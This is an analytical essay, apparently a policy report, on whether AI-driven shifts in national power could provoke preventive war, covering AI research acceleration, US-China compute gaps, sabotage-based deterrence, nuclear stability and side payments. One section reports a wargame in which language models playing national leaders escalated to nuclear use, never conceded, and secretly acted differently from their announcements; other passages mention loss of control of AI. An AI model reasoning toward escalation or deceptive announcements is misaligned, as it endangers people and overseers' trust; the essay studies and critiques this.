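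He thinks AGI would most plausibly outperform people in cyberwar, although it could not easily reach systems with no network connection. This part of his argument is now the most out of date, because AI has become much better at hacking since he wrote in November 2025. His point about resupply would also be weaker if AI sped up factories as well as planning.

### A small lead that turns into a decisive one

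In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. The usual argument for how a state or firm might gain one starts with AI that can do AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces still better AI, and a lead of only months grows until rivals cannot catch up. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the evaluation group METR, some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months.

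In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from an estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled and works out how much algorithmic progress must have increased. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She treats a model's capability as depending on the computing power used to train it multiplied by improvements in algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If both used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.

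New algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, discoveries rise with the square root of labour, so tripling discoveries takes nine times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster, close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff informally report. She writes that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) within a year.

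Even accelerating progress would not automatically give the leader a lasting advantage. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path nine months later. The rival stays nine months behind, but as progress speeds up, those months contain more of it. At twice the old pace, nine months bring as much progress as eighteen did before, and at ten times the old pace, as much as seven and a half years did. If progress then levelled off, the rival would catch up nine months later. The advantage would last only if the leader used those months to stop the rival or kept pulling away for some other reason.

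More computing power could help a leading country extend its lead. Under the square-root rule, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of experimental compute times research labour, so a country with a quarter of the leader's compute and the same labour makes discoveries half as fast. If most of its researchers are AI systems that run on the same scarce chips, its labour also falls to a quarter of the leader's, and it makes discoveries only a quarter as fast. Copying narrows the gap, because a rival that can steal, buy or imitate the leader's models doesn't have to rediscover everything.

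### Ding's case for slow diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, expects AI to change the ranking of states mainly by spreading across whole economies. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, his 2024 book, argues that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, shift power in this way. A broad supply of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary firms matters more than inventing it or dominating the new industry.

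Electricity shows how long a new technology can take to raise productivity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share did not pass half until around 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and routines before the new motors raised productivity much.

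Ding uses this argument to explain why the United States overtook Britain. Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many trades, helped by its many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because it excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that Japan did not do so because it was slower to spread computers through the rest of its economy.

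Ding has since applied the idea directly to AGI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) summarises Ding's distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon of adopting it, and adds that accidents and misuse will use up some of the benefits. Suppose one country gains 10 units of benefit a year from advanced AI and loses 4 to accidents and misuse, while a second country starts two years later, gains 10 a year and loses only 1. Six years after the first country starts, each has a total net gain of 36, and the second is ahead from then on.

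AI may spread faster than electricity did, because firms can download software and AI agents may do some of the reorganising themselves. Early adoption has been quick. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, has 345 million monthly users (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026), equal to about a quarter of China's population. But using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory or a hospital around AI. Ding's theory also barely addresses weapons or cyber capabilities that a government could use without changing its wider economy. Growth could therefore follow his pattern while a few military abilities advance much faster.

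### What is known about the speed of research

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani report that the models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

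METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration in AI progress. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but judged that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

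This evidence covers one company's progress on tasks that can be graded automatically or by a language model. It supports the premise that AI research has begun to speed itself up, which the case for a decisive advantage depends on. It does not directly measure American output or military strength.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. But OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest.

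OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes a "jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in its main results, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A laboratory can thus gain a great deal of labour from AI agents and still need people at many steps.

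A foreign government would struggle to work out from these accounts how fast frontier American AI is advancing, partly because it would lack the best evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise the old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

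### How far behind China is

Outsiders can observe computing capacity much more easily. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units at a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia and estimate how much power its buildings could use. Combining this with chip sales, they estimated that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about fourteen times as much, and they expect the Huawei site to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

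This compares two sites, and other measures of the American lead are very different.

- **Chipmakers.** Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. But some Nvidia chips also serve Chinese firms.
- **Data centres.** Everlyn and colleagues put total capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China, a ratio of at most 2.3 to 1. These figures include ordinary data centres and ignore the quality of the chips. Earlier published estimates for China differed by a factor of fifteen.
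- **Rented computing.** Avdeev (2026), on the Russian site ServerNews, relays a South China Morning Post report that China gets about 1 million H100-equivalents this year through foreign cloud services and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Huawei site.

Access to rented chips depends on foreign permission. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a newsletter article by Parekh (2026), reports that in November Washington and American laboratories moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Parekh puts the American lead in models at nine months, up from three to six months. That is one commentator's estimate, but a growing lead is consistent with China's shortage of chips. China's main advantage is electricity, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the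 one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes a building programme that could help it narrow the gap. Electricity can't fully replace chips, but it allows China to run less efficient ones in larger numbers.

Chinese firms have also released many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a series of striking releases. In Ding's theory, a company that uses a free model well captures most of the productivity gain, so an American firm running a Chinese model adds to American output. China gains influence over which tools developers learn and build on, and its firms may gain customers. Open releases also give almost everyone access to strong models, which makes it harder to keep a lead based on models alone. But the strongest models inside American laboratories cannot be downloaded, and those are the ones speeding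 up research.

### Decades or years

The transition from British to American primacy took about four decades, measured from economic parity to naval parity. By Angus Maddison's estimates, American GDP grew by about 3.9 percent a year between 1870 and 1913 and British GDP by about 1.9 percent, so the United States gained about 2 percent a year on Britain. At market exchange rates, China's GDP was about 64 percent of America's in 2024. The table shows how long it would take to change that ratio, depending on the difference between the two countries' growth rates.

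| One economy's yearly gain on the other | China gains: years to reach 80 percent of US GDP | China gains: years to reach parity | US gains: years until China's relative size halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 11 | 22 | 35 |
| 5 percent | 4.5 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 percent | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7 |

The top row is the pace of the British-American transition, and slow diffusion of AI would probably produce something close to it. The growth gap in the bottom row would be extraordinary. China gained between eight and nine percent a year on the United States in the 2000s, when it was a poor country adopting methods others had developed. A gap that large between two countries at the technological frontier would require AI to transform one economy well before the other.

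Current evidence does not show such a gap in growth. The speed-up METR found is in research, which has to lead to new products, factories and weapons before it changes a country's GDP. A military advantage might skip some of those steps. If a laboratory's models became good enough to find and exploit weaknesses in a rival's defences, the balance of power could change in months while GDP barely moved. The indices researchers use to date power transitions would not show that change.

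## Would a state facing an AI-driven loss of power attack first?

In the bargaining model, a declining state has most reason to attack when power will shift quickly, when war would destroy little, or when it suspects a build-up it can't see. A shift driven by AI could be fast, leaving the rising state little time to compensate the declining one, and much of it would happen inside laboratories that foreign governments can't see into. But the states with most at stake have nuclear weapons, so a war between them could be hugely destructive, which gives them a strong reason not to attack.

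Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies Fearon's commitment problem to superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*. A state that breaks a treaty today loses trade and partners, so it has some reason to keep its word. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those losses, so its earlier promises would not bind it. Delaney thinks a country that built superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. A reader who had investigated the same question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because reliably defeating a nuclear arsenal is so hard. Much of the disagreement about AI and preventive war comes from the difference between these estimates.

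### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic treatment of this question. The newsletter Import AI quotes the paper's four variables from a later version.

Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country to build AGI to keep its lead. The case for war is much weaker if a government expects to catch up, say, nine months later. It then has little reason to risk the destruction of its cities, unless it thinks the leading country will use those months to make its lead permanent.

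An AI programme would be harder to destroy than Iraq's Osirak reactor, a single building that Israel bombed in 1981. Such a programme consists of laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, researchers and models. A model is a file, so a copy stored elsewhere would survive the destruction of the data centre that trained it.

An attack could range from hacking, which is cheap and easy to deny, to missile strikes on another nuclear power's territory.

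A government has less to lose by attacking early if it expects to fight its rival anyway or to face intolerable demands from it. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to use a lead in AI mainly to sell software, that lead would give them no reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They repeat the second conclusion in the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology can do and might use it to make an attack easier, while a state that is behind would have to act on a forecast, against a rival at full strength. The state most likely to start a war may therefore be a leader that expects to lose its lead soon.

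All four variables describe what leaders believe. Import AI points out that this makes advising governments awkward, because convincing them that AI will transform the balance of power could itself make an attack more likely.

### The sabotage proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such attacks could keep the peace. In their view, a state racing for superintelligence threatens all the others, because it could lose control of its AI and endanger every state, or keep control and have the others at its mercy. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with covert operations to spoil training runs and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres.

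They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and claim it already describes the AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them. If the threat of sabotage worked, no state would try for a monopoly, so nobody would need to carry it out.

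Such a threat works only if rivals can see the programme and an attack would succeed, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. The proposal's critics doubt that either condition holds.

### Hundreds of targets and no clear threshold

Three RAND researchers made the early case against the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which Michael Mazarr restates and extends in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The argument is that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets on its territory, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. Finally, the threat gives states a reason to move faster, since a state that reached superintelligence before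 its rival acted could block the attack.

Mazarr's most serious objection to the MAIM proposal is that it would be unstable. Each government would watch the other's laboratories with near-paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He adds that the analogy with mutual assured destruction is backwards, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal means of enforcement.

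He also doubts that the feared moment will come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between a scientific advance and a usable weapon. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic weakens his case on timing but doesn't refute his point about unevenness, since AI still does much better on some research tasks than on others.

Delaney takes the proposal more seriously. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he divides it into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that responds. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true.

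| Claim | Delaney's probability | A main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% | Even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal |
| China sabotages or attacks American AI and delays it by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
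| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in hardened sites |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The same numbers give about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome the RAND critics fear most. These are one analyst's guesses. They count cyberattacks and cut cables as well as missiles, so Burdette and Demelash can be right that war is improbable even if sabotage is fairly likely.

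Delaney answers some of the objections. Today's AI computing is concentrated and fairly easy to damage, so an attacker might not need to hit every target. Vague thresholds can also deter. Russian pilots near NATO airspace, for example, are more careful because they don't know exactly what would get them shot down. China would probably begin with hacking and small-scale sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

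Attacks on data centres have also become more plausible. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, so these attacks are poor evidence of what China or the United States would risk on the other's soil.

### Fearon on disarming strikes and perfect defences

Fearon sets out the most thorough case against panic in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A country that can do this is dangerous to invade, even if it would lose badly on the battlefield.

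Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States, 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and enormous American superiority has not forced it to give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even huge economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear state conquer another.

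To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need either a strike that destroyed the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against a real enemy. The target can also add decoys and move its weapons at random, in ways no intelligence can predict.

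The lack of testing matters because small differences in reliability greatly change an attacker's odds. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently. Its chance of destroying all of them is about 13 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance against each weapon, it would be about 82 percent. An attacker would need hundreds of realistic trials to learn which rate applied, and an AI system that estimated the odds from simulations would face the same problem.

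Fearon argues that hacking would not be enough either. Governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and protect the remaining radio links with printed tables of random codes. Even a successful hack would disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

Defences face similar problems. A state can overwhelm missile defences with decoys and manoeuvring missiles, or bypass them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

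He argues that conflict between nuclear powers would continue in a different form. In a conventional war, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the issue. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more has an advantage, so China might resist American pressure over Taiwan even from a much weaker position.

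### The best case that AI could weaken deterrence

Fearon's argument is about states whose nuclear forces are well prepared, but building submarines and dispersing launchers takes years. If a rival's ability to find them improved over a few months, a state might be exposed until it could restore its deterrent.

Hendrycks and colleagues list ways this could happen. AI could make the oceans "transparent" by revealing where submarines are, pinpoint mobile launchers or greatly improve missile defence. They also describe weapons that would give a state dominance without touching its rival's nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power supply and communications. The victim would have to choose between accepting the damage and starting a nuclear war. Fearon would answer that the victim could threaten nuclear war. His answer is convincing if the attacker is trying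 to destroy the country, but much less so if it does a little damage at a time.

A disarming strike might also not have to be perfect. If AI could cut the expected retaliation from hundreds of warheads to two or three, a reckless government might accept the risk, although almost any government would regard losing two or three cities as a catastrophe. Fearon thinks such a premeditated attack is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, and he concedes that better first-strike weapons would make such a crisis more dangerous.

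*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI could make such a crisis harder to manage. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. One government might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A weaker state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Other states could then try to trick those machines.

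These arguments suggest that AI would increase the risk of a war neither side had planned, but they don't show that it would let any state safely disarm another.

### A mistaken belief is enough

Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to neutralise its arsenal would have the same motive to attack as one that was right. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because the alternative looked worse to them, although many doubted they could win a long war.

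Deterrence can still hold back a frightened government, because the government must also believe that attacking would help. Mueller therefore expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, because an attack that risks little can look worthwhile even when it will probably fail.

Suppose leaders consider nuclear war and domination by a rival equally bad. They think missile strikes would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival's AI project and a 30 percent chance of causing nuclear war. They should strike only if they think the rival is more than 46 percent likely to dominate them otherwise. For covert sabotage with a 10 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of causing nuclear war, the threshold is 9 percent. If they consider nuclear war twice as bad as domination, the thresholds rise to 92 and 18 percent.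 Nuclear deterrence can therefore prevent open strikes unless leaders are almost certain of domination, and still leave sabotage attractive. Sabotage could lead to a larger war if the victim traced it and retaliated.

Beliefs about AI are also easy to distort. Mueller wants the leading country to avoid overselling AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, but notes that AI companies have a larger voice than the government and attract investment by overselling it. He is less sure than many American writers that Chinese leaders are afraid, and thinks they might let the United States develop AGI first, copy its work and try to put the technology to better use. Mazarr similarly reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which adoption matters as much as having the best model.

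Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. These can conflict, since a data centre can't be both well protected and deliberately vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues need data centres to stay vulnerable because their strategy relies on the threat of sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

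The Rideout strategy looks more robust because it doesn't require anyone to judge when a rival has crossed a line. Its weakness is the period before the defences are ready. If China believed that American laboratories would soon be impossible to sabotage, it would have a reason to act before then. The strategy is therefore safer if the leader also gives its rivals less to fear by making promises and accepting limits that they can check.

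### Language models as declining powers

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested a version of preventive reasoning on AI systems. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

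Payne reports that every game between a declining hegemon and a rising challenger included reasoning about acting before the balance shifted. Claude, playing a declining hegemon, wrote of having "limited time before my position deteriorates further". Across the whole tournament, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

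This is weak evidence about how governments would behave, for several reasons:

- At most six of the 21 games used the power-transition scenarios.
- The instructions told the declining state that appearing weak would accelerate its decline and that backing down would bring challenges around the world, which is already most of the argument for fighting.
- Nothing in the rules made the rising state stronger over time, so the games had no real shift in power. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, which also made concessions a losing strategy.
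- No people played the same games for comparison. Earlier research that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.
- The models had probably learned the theory from their training data, and newer ones have replaced all three.

Deadlines changed the results. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a time limit, but won 75 percent of those with one, often by using nuclear weapons. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. But if officials consult such systems in a crisis, a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might advise an attack when told that time was running out.

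### Which states could tolerate the loss

The United States and Russia are best placed to accept an AI-driven decline without fighting, because they have large nuclear arsenals that can launch from land, sea and air. If China overtook the United States, it still could not invade without risking its own cities. Russia has the same protection, but its AI industry is much weaker. Delaney thinks Russia could be more willing than China to sabotage others because it can't hope to catch up.

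China is more vulnerable because it had only about 600 warheads in 2025, far fewer than either of those countries, so the same improvement in an attacker's ability to find weapons would threaten it more. Fearon's argument still applies to China as long as its forces are well hidden and it has time to respond to new threats. A slow American advance would give it that time, but a sudden one might not. Britain depends entirely on submarines, usually with only one on patrol, so technology that made submarines easy to find would endanger it more than it would China. But the United States, Britain's ally, is the state most likely to develop that technology first.

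Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection. Fearon accepts that AI could make conventional forces much better at seizing territory from them. Japan, Germany and South Korea would depend on American promises to defend them, and most countries have no comparable ally. Non-nuclear countries are usually too weak to start a preventive war against a leading AI power, but some might try to build nuclear weapons, and would be exposed to attack until they succeeded.

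Deterrence makes the fear of conquest tolerable for the nuclear powers. It protects their influence abroad much less well, as the Soviet retreat showed, so a government that thinks its survival depends on its allies or markets, or on taking Taiwan, may still believe it is running out of time to act.

Deterrence also depends on someone on the other side fearing retaliation. A rival that had lost control of its AI could not stop it, even under threat of nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues consider such a loss of control the least familiar danger of the AI race, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. A secure nuclear arsenal gives a state a reason to tolerate a rival's success with AI, but does not protect it if the rival loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues' case for sabotage is therefore strongest when a state fears an accident in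 a rival's AI program.

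## Side payments and binding promises in an AI-driven shift

Nuclear deterrence discourages a state that is losing ground from attacking, but gives it no reason to accept the result. The winning state could give it one by sharing its gains. West Germany did this in 1990 by agreeing to pay the Soviet Union, and it could stop the payments if Soviet troops stopped leaving East Germany. A state far ahead in AI would have much more to offer than West Germany had, but its rival might have nothing left to withhold if the payments stopped.

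The United States would most likely make the side payments, and China would be the hardest recipient to satisfy. Researchers have proposed offering profits, shares, access to AI and promises of security, though often for other purposes, such as reducing poverty.

### A share of the profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinary profit. They define a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1 percent of world output. In their illustrative version, the obligation rises in brackets, as income tax does.

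| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket given away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Under the example schedule in the Windfall Clause proposal, a company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would owe about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the schedule's 20 percent bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

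*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion. The company would give away $488 billion. If the money were divided by population, China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive about $80 billion, or less than half a percent of its 2024 GDP. The clause could help poor countries a lot, but it would hardly persuade a great power to accept second place.

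The clause also binds companies, not governments, so a foreign state would have to rely on the courts of the company's home country. To avoid paying, a company might try to move its profits to a subsidiary or sell its AI to a firm that had never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the clause can cover subsidiaries and that the sale price would itself count as profit, but they expect other loopholes to remain. In 2020, when a windfall was much more remote than it is now, they also warned that companies would become less willing to sign as one became more likely, because the promise would then cost them more.

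### A share of the company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let foreigners own part of AI companies. His fullest example is an American firm, "AGI Corp", that sells shares to people and governments worldwide, including strategic rivals of the United States. A single country's stake might be capped at a high level, such as 20 percent. Different classes of share could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, and those with more votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

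The share classes matter a great deal to a rival. Suppose the company has 90 shares with one vote each, nine with ten votes each and one with 1,000 votes, for 1,180 votes in all. A country that bought 20 of the one-vote shares would get a fifth of the profits but only 1.7 percent of the votes.

Bostrom expects foreign ownership to give rivals an alternative to hostility. It would also give rich and influential people in many countries, including the United States, a personal reason to oppose any seizure of the company. American leaders would pledge not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes, ideally in laws and treaties. The company would place many of its data centres abroad, where host governments could seize them if the United States broke these pledges.

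He also suggests remote shutdown switches. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could force a shutdown by withholding theirs, but China could not do so alone. A United States with a decisive strategic advantage might also remove the switches from data centres on its own soil.

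*Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, a reply to the proposal, summarises Bostrom's main argument that the proposal is robust, which is that property rights are well tested, unlike a newly invented institution. But property rights have a worse record between hostile states. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Chinese leaders know that their own foreign assets could be frozen too. The United States already reviews foreign investments and can block them or restrict investors' voting rights.

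Bostrom concedes that even rivals who owned a large stake and trusted the United States to honour it would run their own AGI projects, because Washington might refuse to export the strongest AI. He thinks ownership might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. In a preamble to a later version, he describes the model as basically the status quo and says he doesn't hold it with very high conviction.

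### Access to models and chips

A leader could also share the technology. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing the inputs for building AI, such as computing power, from sharing access to finished systems or the money they earn. One motive they list is to make losing an AI race look less bad. In the RAND model of the race, this means raising the loser's payoff.

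Access to an AI model is easy to withdraw if it comes through an application programming interface (API), where the model stays on the owner's computers and users send it requests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes four new institutions, including an American-led partnership whose members could use a jointly trained model through an API. Licensed organisations in member countries might instead receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A country that has the weights can keep using them after a quarrel.

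Model weights are a far more credible side payment than API access, but giving them away is also more dangerous. A rival could adapt the model for military use or speed up its own research with it. Clare and colleagues list this spread of risky abilities among the obstacles to sharing, along with companies' reluctance to give up valuable assets and competition between the United States and China. They add that recipients may become dependent on the countries that supply them. A government that fears American dominance would gain little security from a service that Washington could switch off.

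### Cheap to pay, hard to believe

If AI makes the leading economy grow very quickly, a payment that looks enormous today could become trivial for it, but that growth would also change its reasons for keeping a promise to pay.

Suppose the leader's economy produces 100 a year now and will produce 1,000 a year after AI transforms it. The leader can stop any future payment at any time, at a cost of 10 a year in lost trade and trust. The table compares three offers.

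| Offer | Paid in a year now | Paid in a year after the growth | Would stopping pay after the growth? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One transfer of 10 now | 10 | 0 | Nothing left to stop |
| A fixed 5 a year | 5 | 5 | No, it saves 5 and costs 10 |
| 2 percent of output | 2 | 20 | Yes, it saves 20 and costs 10 |

Over the year before the growth and the year after it, the percentage is worth 22 to the rival if the leader keeps its word, and only 2 if the leader stops paying. Ignoring interest, the rival should prefer the single transfer of 10 unless it thinks the chance of receiving the later 20 is above 40 percent, since 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10. The rival has little reason to be that confident, because the leader would be better off if it stopped paying.

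Growth means the leader can afford to give ten times as much, but it can still credibly promise only 10 a year, because that is what it would lose by breaking its word. If that loss also grew tenfold, the 2 percent would be safe. But AI may reduce the loss, because a country whose machines can make almost anything needs its trading partners less.

The fixed payment of 5 a year remains credible and becomes easier to make every year. Its weakness is that the rival still receives only 5 after the other economy has grown from 100 to 1,000.

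A very rich leading power might keep paying out of mild generosity, since it would hardly notice 2 percent. Bostrom makes this argument using the example of someone who owns a thousand galaxies and gives away 0.1 percent of them. But he doubts that this prospect would reassure many governments beforehand. He also notes that some people want to rank above others, which no amount of wealth can make possible for everyone. Payments could therefore make a country richer without restoring its primacy.

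### Promising not to use the advantage

Money also matters less to a government that fears for its survival. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a fast scenario in which the first project to build superintelligence could disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project could then choose whether to give any power back.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive strategic advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as not doing so even when it would be easy.

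Two problems recur in their analysis. The power-shift problem, which Delaney raised about treaties, is that a penalty that restrains the United States today may not restrain it once it is dominant. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, either because an election brings in new leaders or because power changes the existing ones.

States often try to show their intentions through costly signals. Patell and Guest sort these signals into four kinds, depending on when the state bears the cost and whether later behaviour affects it.

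| Signal | How the cost works | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Falls later, only if the state breaks its word | A public pledge | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk costs | Falls now, whatever happens later | Spending on a mobilisation | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment costs | Falls later, whatever happens | Upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
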